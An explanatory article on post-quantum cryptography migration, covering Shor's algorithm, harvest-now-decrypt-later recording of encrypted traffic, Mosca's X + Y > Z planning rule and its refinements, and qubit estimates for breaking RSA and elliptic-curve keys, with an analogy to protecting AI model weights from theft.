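# Post-quantum migration planning as a model for protecting AI model weights

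## What will a quantum computer break, and why act before one exists?

Post-quantum migration is the worldwide replacement of the cryptography behind most digital communication with algorithms that should withstand a quantum computer. Such a computer calculates with quantum states, called qubits, instead of bits, and it would solve a handful of mathematical problems in vastly fewer steps than any known method for ordinary computers. The security of the internet depends on two of those problems being hard to solve. As far as the public knows, nobody has built a quantum computer large and reliable enough to solve them at the sizes used in practice. Governments and companies have begun the replacement anyway, and they have had to work out how early to start without knowing when an attacker will have such a computer. Their method is relevant to anyone protecting something a future attacker will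 want, including the companies that hold the most capable AI models.

### Agreeing on a key, and signing

Most encryption is symmetric, meaning that the same secret key encrypts and decrypts a message. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the usual cipher, and AES-256 is the version with a 256-bit key. Symmetric ciphers are fast and strong, but both sides need the same key. A browser that contacts a shop for the first time shares no key with the shop's server, and anything it sends to create one crosses a network where others may be listening.

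Public-key cryptography, which dates from the 1970s, closes that gap with pairs of keys. The owner publishes one key and keeps the other private. A mathematical relation links the two keys, and it is easy to compute in one direction but impractically slow to reverse on an ordinary computer.

One use of public-key cryptography is key establishment, in which two parties agree on a shared secret key over an open channel. In the Diffie-Hellman method, a browser and a server use a public prime, say 23, and a public base, say 5. The browser picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power and sends the remainder on division by 23, which is 8. The server picks 15 and sends 19, calculated the same way. The browser then raises 19 to the power 6, the server raises 8 to the power 15, and both get the remainder 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19 but not 2. To get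 it, she must find which power of 5 leaves the remainder 8, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. With a prime this small, that takes a minute or so. With a prime of several hundred digits, no known method on an ordinary computer finishes in any useful time. Elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman works the same way with points on a curve, which allows much shorter keys. RSA (Rivest-Shamir-Adleman) relies on a different problem, recovering two large primes from their product, which is much harder than multiplying them.

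The other use is the digital signature, which mathematically proves who produced a message or a piece of software and that nobody has altered it. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A phone checks the signature on an update before installing it.

When you visit a secure website, your browser and the server begin with an exchange called the handshake, which is part of the Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol. The server signs part of the handshake to show that it is the real site, and the two sides establish a shared key. AES then encrypts everything they send afterwards, using keys derived from the handshake.

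### What Shor's algorithm would break

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to solve both puzzles. To factor a number N, his method starts with a smaller number *a*. The remainders of *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on after division by N eventually repeat, with some period *r*. If *r* is even, the numbers just below and just above *a* to the power *r*/2 will usually share factors with N. For N = 15 and *a* = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then start again, so *r* is 4. Seven squared is 49, and 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, while 50 shares the factor 5.

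For numbers as large as those RSA uses, the period is too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can run the calculation on a superposition of exponents and use interference between the results to find the period. A variant of the same method solves discrete logarithms, including those on elliptic curves. Longer keys help little, because doubling the length of an RSA number multiplies the quantum work by only about eight.

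*Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memorandum to all federal agencies from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets their computing policy, lists the algorithms vulnerable to a quantum computer. It names Diffie-Hellman in its ordinary and elliptic-curve forms, the related Menezes-Qu-Vanstone exchange, RSA for both encryption and signatures, and the signature algorithms DSA and ECDSA. It also encourages agencies to treat any other public-key algorithm as vulnerable unless someone has definitively shown that it resists quantum attack. The memorandum calls a quantum computer large and reliable enough to break the public-key cryptography in common use a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC. OMB knows of none but thinks one may arrive in the coming decade. The day a CRQC first works is nicknamed Q-Day.

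A quantum computer would not break symmetric ciphers with long enough keys. The best general quantum attack on them, Grover's search algorithm, reduces the number of steps to the square root of the number of possible keys. For AES-256 that leaves 2 to the power 128 steps, which would take a machine running a billion billion steps a second roughly ten trillion years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, tells phone owners not to worry about disk encryption if its keys are long enough, but says that how a device gets those keys and authenticates software is a problem. The US National Security Agency (NSA) takes the same view of symmetric ciphers for classified and military systems, and Stern's (2026) slides on its approved algorithms list AES-256 as quantum-resistant. One line in OMB's appendix seems to conflict with this view. It tells agencies to avoid "symmetric-key-based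 protocols" and gives no reason. It may refer to schemes that use symmetric cryptography to distribute keys, not to the ciphers themselves, but OMB does not say.

### The replacements

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and that cryptographers believe can resist quantum attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran an open competition for them and issued the first three standards in August 2024. FIPS 203 specifies ML-KEM, for key establishment, and FIPS 204 specifies ML-DSA, for digital signatures. FIPS 205 specifies SLH-DSA, which is also for signatures but is slower than ML-DSA and produces larger ones. OMB describes it as a fallback because it is based on different mathematics.

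ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard to solve. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of them faster than earlier methods, though only at key sizes far beyond any in use. According to Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026), Anthropic said the results lowered its "long-term confidence in structured lattices", but it still ranked both standards among the strongest available.

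*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the standards. The group expects others to improve the attack soon, and does not know whether any improvement will reach the sizes in use. It still advised everyone to continue migrating, because a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires could break the old algorithms. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave the same advice, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

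Anyone who migrates now can take two precautions. The first is to use a hybrid, which combines an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. The second is crypto-agility, which means building systems so that an algorithm can be replaced without a redesign.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

A CRQC threatens messages sent before Q-Day as well as after it, because attackers can record encrypted data today and read it once someone can break the encryption. This practice, called harvest now, decrypt later, is why the world cannot wait for a CRQC before acting.

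The attacker first needs a place to copy traffic from, such as a tap on a backbone fibre, a cooperating internet provider or a presence in a data centre. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) adds the manipulation of internet routes so that traffic passes through a network the attacker controls. A passive tap copies traffic without changing it, so it sets off no alarm.

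*On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues, 2026) examines what an attacker has to store. Good ciphertext looks like random noise, so it does not compress. The attacker must also keep the opening handshake byte for byte, because TLS mixes a hash of it into the session keys. An attacker who trims the handshake to save space cannot derive those keys.

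The attacker then waits, which *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* treats as nearly free, with storage costs tending towards zero while the secrets keep their value. Blanco-Romero and colleagues are more careful, and their model lets annual changes in storage prices range from a 10 per cent rise to a 20 per cent fall. AI companies' demand for hardware has pushed up the price of some storage media.

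Once a CRQC exists, the attacker can take the two public values from the recorded handshake (8 and 19 in the small example) and run Shor's algorithm to recover one of the private numbers. An ordinary computer can do the rest. The attacker uses the private number to compute the shared secret, then derives the AES session keys from the shared secret and the handshake using the protocol's published method. Those keys decrypt the recording, so the attacker never has to break AES.

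Blanco-Romero and colleagues tested the whole sequence without a quantum computer. They altered common encryption software to log the private values a CRQC would compute, recorded the traffic, and gave their decryption program only the recording and those values. The program rebuilt the session keys and read the data for every protocol they tried, including the current version of TLS (1.3) and SSH, which administrators use to control remote machines. The test shows that the quantum step is the only one missing. However, the traffic was recorded within one computer, where no packets are lost, so the test shows little about how complete a recording from a real tap would be.

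The forward secrecy in modern protocols does not protect recorded sessions from a quantum computer. Each session uses fresh private values that both sides then discard, so a thief who later steals the server's long-term key learns nothing about past sessions. But the matching public values crossed the network and are in the recording, and Shor's algorithm can compute the discarded private values from them.

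Forward secrecy does increase the attacker's workload. In an older mode of TLS 1.2, the browser encrypts the secret with the server's RSA key, so one quantum computation opens every session that used that key. TLS 1.3 requires a separate computation for each session, and SSH can require several per session because it can repeat the full key exchange mid-session. Blanco-Romero and colleagues set SSH to do this as often as they were willing to, and found that decrypting five megabytes of traffic then took 37 separate key recoveries. TLS 1.3 can also refresh its keys, but it derives each new key from the last without fresh randomness, so an attacker who recovers the first key can derive the rest.

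Upgrading later does not protect traffic that has already been recorded. When a hospital switches its server to ML-KEM, the new algorithm protects only sessions from that day on. An attacker's earlier recordings still contain the old public values, and the hospital cannot re-encrypt them. According to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*, Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told congressional staff in November 2026 that policymakers tend to pay for security after an incident, which is too late in this case. The harm depends on how long the data matters. Health records may need 25 to 50 years of secrecy, and classified messages more than 25, so planners weigh the life of a secret and the length of the migration against the time left until Q-Day.

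### Does anyone actually do it?

US officials have warned with varying firmness that adversaries may be collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), the presidential order that set the federal deadlines, calls this a "risk." CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* covers a December 2026 release in which the NSA went further, stating that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose. CBS's report gives no evidence for the claim. The NSA may well have evidence it cannot publish, but it is also urging its audience to make a costly upgrade.

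The wording varies more outside government. One expert told Tech Monitor that collection was "at least a sensible working assumption". Andersen Cheng, who says he coined the phrase "harvest now, decrypt later", claimed in the same article that the heads of several Western intelligence agencies had warned of it happening in plain sight. His company sells quantum-safe encryption, so he has a commercial reason to repeat such warnings.

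Better evidence comes from the rules on how long intelligence agencies may keep communications they cannot read. US law sets a five-year limit on holding certain communications to or from Americans, but the text on the government's govinfo site makes an exception for those that are "enciphered". Leaked NSA procedures from 2013 are looser still. *Is the NSA keeping your encrypted traffic forever?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, quotes a clause that lets the agency retain encrypted material for as long as it is useful for codebreaking. Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls the clause "broad, circular, and technically incoherent" and notes that outside commentators took it to let the agency keep all the encrypted data it picks up incidentally. An NSA records schedule at the National Archives has a similar provision for some intercepted traffic, with a review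 every five years. These rules cover only one country and do not mention quantum computers, but they show that a large signals-intelligence agency routinely keeps unreadable traffic in the hope of reading it later. There is little reason to think its rivals are more restrained.

In at least one famous case, a state stored encrypted messages and read them years later. During the Second World War, Soviet services enciphered messages with one-time pads, random keys as long as the message itself, which no attacker can break if the sender uses each key only once. However, the Soviets issued some pads in duplicate. American analysts began work on the stored messages in 1943 under the code name Venona and continued until 1980. The agents they exposed included Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project. QNu Labs (2026), a vendor of quantum-security products, presents harvest now, decrypt later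 as Venona on modern equipment. The two are alike in that a state kept ciphertext for decades and still found it worth reading. The methods are less alike, because Venona succeeded through Soviet reuse of keys, and the analysts who started it were not relying on a machine that nobody had built.

It is well documented that states intercept encrypted traffic in bulk and keep some of it for a long time. It is plausible, and officials assert, that some state is choosing what to collect based on what a quantum computer will be able to decrypt, but nobody has proved this in public, and proof may never come. The consultant's essay *You Cannot Detect Harvest Now, Decrypt Later (HNDL)* describes company boards that asked for evidence that somebody was targeting them, and vendors ready to sell them a detector. A passive tap leaves no trace for the victim to find, which supports the essay's claim that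 harvesting can't be detected. A company that waits for proof of harvesting will probably learn of it only when the plaintext turns up.

### What storage and selection allow

A sceptic has a better argument than the lack of proof, which is that nobody can keep and decrypt everything. According to Blanco-Romero and colleagues, people and their devices send about 8.8 zettabytes (8.8 billion terabytes) over broadband networks in a year. They estimate that storing one year's traffic at commercial cloud prices would cost about $107 billion annually, excluding the cost of intercepting it.

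Decryption capacity looks even more limited. The cited estimates are that a future quantum computer would take hours to days to recover one elliptic-curve key of a common type. Even at one hour per key, a single machine running without pause would recover 8,760 keys a year, while the world opens something like ten trillion sessions a day. Nearly all recorded traffic would stay unread, and the threat to an ordinary household's shopping is slight.

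An attacker would not want to store all the world's traffic. Storing one per cent of a year's traffic costs about $1.1 billion a year at the same cloud prices. A state that bought its own tape would pay about $5.25 a terabyte once, or some $460 million for the same traffic. Over ten years, with traffic growing, storing one per cent would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion under the cloud-price model. That is a lot of money even for a large state, but selecting less traffic would reduce the cost in proportion.

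Attackers can also easily choose which traffic to record. A TLS connection normally reveals the server's address and name, so an attacker can keep traffic from a ministry or a hospital network and ignore streamed films. A newer feature, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the server's name, but it helps only where many sites share an address. Valuable sessions also tend to be small, and the useful part, such as a password, often comes near the start. Limited resources therefore protect dull traffic but do little to protect the sessions an attacker would choose first. Traffic inside a private network is at less risk because an attacker has to get into the network before recording it.

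### Signatures can be forged only after Q-Day

Digital signatures do not have the harvesting problem. A browser checks a server's signature when it connects, so a forger who breaks the signing key ten years later cannot impersonate the server in a conversation that has ended. Goldberg and Voci make the same distinction in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, a post for the network company Cloudflare. They write that post-quantum encryption is needed today, while post-quantum authentication stops attacks that become possible only once a CRQC exists.

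Once a quantum computer can break current cryptography, though, forgery could do more damage than decryption. Decrypting old messages exposes secrets, but forging a signature lets an attacker impersonate a bank's server, log in as an administrator, or send out malware that a device accepts as a genuine update.

The work cannot wait, even though this threat begins later. Many devices check their firmware (the low-level software that starts them up) with a key stored in hardware that is hard or impossible to change. In December 2026 the NSA warned that buyers who omit quantum-resistant protection for such components at purchase may have to replace the hardware later, according to Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems*. A controller that an electricity company installs this year and plans to use for twenty years may still be in service on Q-Day,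 when it would accept forged firmware. Buyers therefore have to decide on protection for such equipment when they purchase it, just as senders have to decide on protection for a message when they send it.

### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model on other hardware, beyond its maker's monitoring and restrictions. The original stays in place, so the maker may not notice the theft. New passwords, better encryption or a rebuilt data centre cannot protect weights that have already been copied, just as switching to ML-KEM cannot protect traffic that has already been recorded. Philip Reiner, who heads the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that AI companies need to secure their models like the national security assets they have become. Protection that would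 hold against a determined state takes years to put in place, and the most capable attackers, states aided by AI systems more capable than today's, may not exist yet. Like cryptographers preparing for quantum computers, AI companies therefore have to start building their defences before those attackers arrive.

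## How does Mosca's inequality work?

Planners compare these lengths of time using a rule named after Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada and a co-founder of its Institute for Quantum Computing. He presented it at a workshop of the European standards body ETSI in 2013. *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015), a short note based on a conference talk in Tokyo, set out the problem for cryptographers. The magazine IEEE Security & Privacy published a version in 2018.

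The rule needs three numbers of years:

- X, the shelf life, is how long something must stay protected, counted from the moment someone sends it or puts it into use.
- Y, the migration time, is how long it takes to put the new protection in place, counted from today.
- Z, the threat time, is how long it will be, also from today, until an attacker can defeat the present protection.

Mosca (2016) states the rule in *The quantum threat to cryptography*, slides for a talk in Vienna: "If x + y > z, then worry." The slides label it a "Theorem" (Mosca's quotation marks). They define z as the time until someone builds a large quantum computer "or for any other relevant advance", so the inequality does not require the attacker to use a quantum computer. In principle, a planner could try it on AI model weights.

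### The last record sent the old way

Suppose an organisation starts migrating today and finishes in Y years. Until then, some of its traffic still uses the old key establishment, and an eavesdropper can record it. The last record sent the old way, in year Y, must stay secret for X more years, until year Y + X. If a CRQC arrives in Z years and X + Y is greater than Z, an attacker who kept a copy can read the record while it still matters.

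The last record is the right one to test because its secrecy has to hold until the latest date. If it is safe, so is every earlier record with the same shelf life. *Post-Quantum Security* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the same reasoning and notes that a company very likely keeps producing confidential data throughout the migration, especially at its end.

The same timeline shows how bad a failure would be. The last record becomes readable in year Z, or in year Y if the CRQC arrived before the record existed, and it stops mattering in year Y + X. The time in between is its exposure:

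exposure = min(X, X + Y − Z)

Exposure is capped at X because a record can't be exposed for longer than its shelf life. A negative result means that the record is safe, and its size is the slack in the plan. To avoid any exposure, the organisation must start migrating within Z − X − Y years. Z shrinks by a year every year while X and Y stay the same, so each year of waiting uses up a year of slack.

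*Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* (Mosca, 2015), an article for the IT-audit association ISACA, works backwards from when the threat is expected to arrive. If data needs 5 years of confidentiality and the threat is 15 years off, the organisation has under 10 years to finish retooling. If the threat is 10 years off and retooling takes 11, the organisation is already too late, even for data that needs no lasting confidentiality.

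### Three assets

The results differ widely between assets, even with the same migration time and threat. The table assumes that Y is 5 years and Z is 10.

| Asset | X | X + Y − Z | Result | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 25 | 20 | last record exposed for 20 years | 20 years ago |
| Login session | 0 | −5 | five years of slack | 5 years from now |
| Device with a fixed verification key | 15 | 10 | last device exposed for 10 years | 10 years ago |

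The hospital sends its last record with the old encryption in year 5 and has to keep it secret until year 30, but an attacker can read it from year 10. No plan that starts now can pass the test, because even if the hospital switched every system overnight, a record it sent yesterday would need protection for 25 years and get it for 10. Migrating still limits how many records are exposed. In year 10, records up to 25 years old are still sensitive, so an attacker who had been recording all along could use everything sent in the 15 years before today. A five-year migration exposes another five years of records, and finishing a year sooner protects one year's worth.

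For the login session, X covers only the signature that proves the server's identity. The signature has no use after the session ends, so X is zero and the company can wait up to five years before it starts migrating. A password sent during the session is a separate asset with its own shelf life, which may be long if the user never changes it.

The device might be an industrial controller whose verification key is burned into its hardware. The buyer keeps purchasing these controllers until year 5, when the replacement is ready. The last one stays in service until year 20, and from year 10 a forger can sign updates that it will accept.

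### Signatures, and equipment that outlives them

Signatures usually need only a simpler test, Y > Z. A signature checked once, on the spot, as in the login session, has no shelf life, so the only danger is that the CRQC arrives before the migration ends. Mosca listed this case separately on the Vienna slides, writing that if y is greater than z, then systems "will collapse in z years with no quick fix."

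The exposure formula is misleading for signatures because it measures how long one old item stays vulnerable. If Y were 7 and Z were 5, the exposure of the last login would be min(0, 2) = 0, although a forger would have had two years to impersonate the server in every session. The useful measure for signatures is Y − Z, the length of time during which forgery is possible.

*Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, uses a version of the signature test. Signatures prove who may spend a coin, so there is no shelf life to add, and the study compares the delay before starting plus the migration time with the time until a CRQC arrives. If the networks start in 2026, they finish between 2029 and 2031, well before a CRQC that arrives in 2035. In the scenarios tested, they finished too late only when they delayed starting until about 2033 and the CRQC came early.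 The study calls this result qualitative, because a finer set of scenarios would turn up other combinations of late start and early CRQC. It concludes that the obstacle is governance, meaning how long a network with no central owner takes to agree on a change.

Some signatures do have a shelf life. *Post-quantum cryptography overview* (2016), from the security consultancy NCC Group, defines x as how long secrets must stay secret "or our signatures remain trustworthy". For example, a forger with a CRQC could produce a rival version of a signed thirty-year lease and backdate it. This is easier to remedy than the exposure of recorded traffic, because at any time before Q-Day the parties can sign the lease again with a new algorithm or have a trusted archive timestamp it.

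The full test X + Y > Z also applies to equipment whose verification key cannot be changed. X is then the device's service life, rather than the time a medical record, for example, must stay secret. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a method for assessing the wide-area networks that link an organisation's sites, therefore calculates two margins for every service. The confidentiality margin uses the remaining life of the data. The authentication margin uses the required life of the identity, the signed software or the trust anchor (the built-in key that a device relies on to check everything else). A service can be safe on one margin but not the other. Owners can scrap a vulnerable device or disconnect it from the network, an option they don't have with data.

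### When nobody knows Z

Nobody knows Z, though all of these sums treat it as known. A planner can instead use a probability for each year and ask how likely a CRQC is to exist by year X + Y. The figures in this table are invented to show the method.

| Years from now | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 25 | 29 to 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented chance that a CRQC exists | 4% | 8% | 14% | 21% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 94% | 95% | 96% | 98% | 99% |

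The invented odds reach 50 per cent in year 10, which matches the single estimate of Z = 10 used above. Suppose a fourth asset, the papers of a business negotiation, must stay secret for 4 years. With Y = 5, X + Y is 9, one year less than Z, so the asset passes the simple rule. But the table gives a 40 per cent chance that the plan fails.

The next table shows how the chance of failure changes if the migration takes one year less or one year more.

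| Asset | X | Y = 4 | Y = 5 | Y = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login session | 0 | 4% | 8% | 14% |
| Negotiation papers | 4 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Device with a fixed key | 15 | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| Medical records | 25 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

A one-year delay in migration raises the chance of failure most for the negotiation papers, because they must stay secret into the years when a CRQC is most likely to appear. It barely changes the chance for the medical records, because the last record will almost certainly become readable while it must still be secret, whatever the hospital does. But the delay still exposes another year of records to the attacker, which the chance of failure doesn't reflect.

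Planners can also calculate expected exposure from the chance that a CRQC exists each year. The last of the negotiation papers is sensitive from year 5 to year 9, while that chance rises from 8 to 40 per cent. Adding up the chances across those four years gives an expected exposure of about 0.9 years. If the migration takes six years instead of five, expected exposure rises to about 1.2 years.

A planner also has to decide how much risk to accept. On these odds, a planner who accepts a one-in-ten chance of failure must keep X + Y to little more than 5 years, even though the even-odds date is 10 years away. Any migration deadline implies such a choice, because each date carries a different probability of failure. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body for the finance industry, tells organisations to judge their urgency by shelf lives, migration times and, "most importantly, risk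 appetites".

### Objections and refinements

Critics say the rule is falsely precise. X + Y > Z looks like a theorem, but Z is a guess, and changing it by a year can flip the answer. This is a fair criticism of how many people use the rule, but less fair to Mosca, who answered the question "What is 'z'?" in his slides with odds. Probabilities still involve guesswork, though. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) replaces the single date with a band of risk over time. The lower edge extends known progress linearly. The upper edge is exponential and assumes a meaningful probability of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2028, so it will not convince readers who reject that assumption.

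A more practical approach is to find out which decisions depend on Z. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* uses threat times of 5, 10 and 15 years as scenarios, not forecasts. It converts each margin, X + Y − Z, into a score that rises from 0 at −5 years or lower to 2.5 at zero and 5 at +5 years or more. With Y = 5, the medical records and the fixed-key device score 5 in all three scenarios, so their owners can act without settling which threat time is right. The negotiation papers score 4.5, 2 and 0 as Z increases, and the login session scores 2.5 if Z is 5 and 0 otherwise. Because the score changes gradually around X + Y = Z, an asset just on the safe side still shows up for review.

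Some organisations work out a single X, Y and Z for everything they own, but the resulting number describes none of their assets, as the table of three shows. Mosca told his audience in Vienna to assess the three quantities across "the range of information assets and business functions". *A Methodology for Quantum Risk Assessment*, by Mosca and Mulholland, turned that advice into a procedure for organisations. Their later version, *An Updated Methodology for Quantum Risk Assessment*, puts more weight on whether an organisation is ready to migrate and how resilient its cryptography is. The advice is sound, though Mosca has a commercial interest in organisations carrying out such assessments because he runs evolutionQ, a company that advises on them.

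The rule also leaves out money. It gives the same result for a hospital's records and a canteen's menus if both have the same three numbers. Engineers at the US cable company Comcast partly addressed this with the Crypto Agility Risk Assessment Framework (CARAF), which calculates risk as the timeline multiplied by cost. *Crypto Agility* (Ma, 2021) sorts X, Y and Z into four bands each, so that a shelf life of up to 5 years counts as low risk and one above 20 as critical. *Crypto Agility Risk Assessment Framework (CARAF)* (Rashidi) pairs the inequality with the cost of securing the asset. The owner secures the asset if X + Y is greater than Z and protection is cheap, accepts the risk if X + Y is smaller and protection is expensive, and phases the asset out in the other two cases. The scheme is quick to apply, but its bands bring back the abrupt cutoffs, because a migration of 5 years and one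 of 6 get different grades.

*Towards a Unified Quantum Risk Assessment* (Grigaliūnas and Brūzgienė) extends the inequality into the Quantum-Adjusted Risk Score (QARS), which combines the timeline with the data's sensitivity and exposure. The score can rank assets, but it has no unit, so a manager cannot weigh it against the cost of an ordinary security fix. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (Shaw, 2026) reimplemented the published equations and found that an asset already protected by ML-KEM could still score 0.67 out of 1.

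Shaw's own proposal replaces the yes-or-no answer with an estimate, in dollars, of the expected harm from each further year of delay. In its simplest form, the estimate multiplies the harm that a year's new data would cause if disclosed by the share of the data that an eavesdropper can record and by the chance that a CRQC arrives within the data's shelf life. For example, suppose a hospital and a law firm each send data every year that could cause $10 million of harm if disclosed, half of it recordable, and the invented odds above apply. For hospital records with a 25-year shelf life, the expected harm from a year's delay is $10 million × 0.5 × 98 per cent, or $4.9 million. For legal papers with a 4-year shelf life, it is $200,000. Both organisations should migrate, but the hospital has far more reason to do so quickly.

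Shaw's full formula also accounts for ordinary theft. If hackers are likely to steal a database anyway, a quantum computer adds little to the harm. With a constant hazard of 0.2 a year, for example, the data has only about a one in seven chance of remaining unstolen after ten years. An organisation in that position should probably fix its everyday security first.

Shaw tried the method on the designs of four public systems. In MOSIP, a national identity platform, the packets of personal data sent from enrolment centres moved from sixth to first on a list of priorities, because they must stay secret for 50 years and ordinary thieves rarely get at them. Delay cost an estimated $800,700 a year from the quantum threat and $10,000 from ordinary theft. In a banking system whose records last 5 to 15 years, the quantum threat did not change the order of any two assets. Across the four systems, uncertainty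 about the arrival date accounted for only 3 to 17 per cent of the spread in the quantum cost of the most important asset, while the value of the data and how often it is replaced accounted for 73 to 91 per cent. If that holds in practice, organisations spend too much time arguing about Z and too little finding out what their data is worth. The evidence is thin, though. All of Shaw's inputs are assumptions based on public documents, the percentages depend on the ranges chosen for those inputs, and there is no data on real losses to check the results against.

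The remaining objection is that Y treats a migration as either finished or not, whereas real organisations move one system at a time. If a hospital moves its traffic across evenly over five years, it sends about two and a half years' worth of records the old way, half of what it would send if everything switched on the last day. Moving the most sensitive systems first cuts the harm further. Shaw's prices can be used to order the work by dividing the yearly cost of leaving each job undone by the time the job takes, with the highest result going first. In the four test systems, a single list of ordinary and quantum security fixes ordered this way came within 5 to 10 per cent of the lowest possible loss. Doing all the ordinary fixes before the quantum ones, or the reverse, led to losses 27 to 150 per cent above the minimum.

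Simon Baradziej, whose comparison of migration models Shaw summarises, observes that delaying migration differs from delaying most investments. Most can be postponed without losing options, but when someone is recording the traffic, some of what the migration was meant to protect is lost during the wait for better algorithms and better estimates of Z. He also found that the models gave conflicting advice because of three choices: how they represent the arrival of a CRQC, whether they count interception as an immediate harm, and the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, harm 25 years away counts for less than a third of the same harm today, which is enough to make delay look acceptable for the records that need protection longest.

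Mosca wrote that there was "no fundamental reason for panic or rush", and that a concerted effort then would avoid a rush later. He advised organisations to ask suppliers for quantum-safe options and to keep the cost of switching low. Both steps shorten Y, which he called the part of the equation "we have some control over".

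## How do planners estimate when a quantum attacker will arrive?

To estimate Z, the time until a CRQC arrives, planners compare the machine an attack needs with the best machine that exists. Theorists design attacks on paper and count the resources they require, while engineers report the capabilities of the machines they build. Better machines and more efficient attack designs have both narrowed the gap, but the designs account for most of the change so far.

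### Physical and logical qubits

A physical qubit is a piece of hardware, such as a superconducting circuit or a trapped atom. Good ones make an error about once in a thousand operations. Breaking one key takes at least tens of millions of operations, so an attack run directly on physical qubits would produce only noise.

Error correction spreads the information of one reliable logical qubit over many physical ones. The machine keeps comparing groups of physical qubits without reading the information they jointly hold, and an ordinary computer uses the mismatches to work out which errors occurred. Each increase in the number of physical qubits cuts the remaining errors by a further factor, but only if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold. Above it, the extra qubits add more errors than they remove.

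The number of physical qubits an attack needs depends on how reliable its logical qubits must be. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Google's Gidney (2025) estimates the number for RSA-2048, which uses a 2,048-bit key. He allows each logical qubit one error in a million billion rounds of error checking. With the surface code, a common error-correction scheme for qubits on a flat grid, each active logical qubit then needs 1,352 physical qubits, while idle ones can be packed more tightly and need 430 each. His attack uses 1,280 idle logical qubits (550,400 physical qubits), 131 active ones (177,112) and a work area the size of another 126 active ones (170,352). The total is 897,864 physical qubits, which he rounds up to a million.

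### What an attack needs

Estimates of what it would take to break RSA-2048 used to be far higher. In 2009, Van Meter and colleagues put the figure at 6.5 billion physical qubits running for 410 days. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019), Gidney and Ekerå compiled earlier estimates and lowered the requirement to 20 million qubits running for eight hours. They assumed a grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours, one error per thousand operations, a round of error checks every microsecond and a control system that reacts in ten microseconds. They called their results ballpark figures with large uncertainties.

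Gidney kept all of these assumptions in 2025. One run of his attack takes about 12 hours, and the attacker needs about nine runs, plus a few more to replace failures. That comes to five days, which he rounds up to a week. The 2019 design used about 6 million qubit-days (qubits multiplied by days) and the 2025 design uses about 4.5 million, so most of the twentyfold saving in qubits came from running for longer. The saving still matters a great deal for Z, because machine size is the main obstacle and an attacker with a recorded session can wait a week.

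Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the qubit count tenfold again without changing his hardware assumptions. The lower figures published in 2026 are consistent with this, because they apply to a different kind of key, different hardware or both.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google researchers, estimates the quantum computing resources needed to break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC-256) instead of RSA. It studies secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. Because elliptic-curve keys are shorter than RSA keys, a smaller quantum computer can break them. One version of the attack needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both set. It is the most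 resource-intensive step on an error-corrected machine, so the number of Toffoli gates largely determines the run time.

Either version would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits on hardware like Gidney's. At 15 microseconds per gate, the version with 70 million gates would take about 18 minutes and the one with 90 million about 23. Half of the calculation does not depend on the victim's key, so an attacker could do it in advance and finish the faster version about nine minutes after seeing the key. The most efficient earlier design, for a machine that computes with light, needed about 9 million physical qubits.

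In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), Cain, Xu and colleagues base their design on different hardware, neutral atoms held in place by laser beams. They all work at Oratomic, a California company that stands to gain from interest in such machines. The lasers can also move the atoms so that distant ones interact, which allows much denser error correction. About 5,300 atoms store 1,480 logical qubits, not counting the atoms that do the checking. But a round of checks takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than Google assumes for superconducting circuits.

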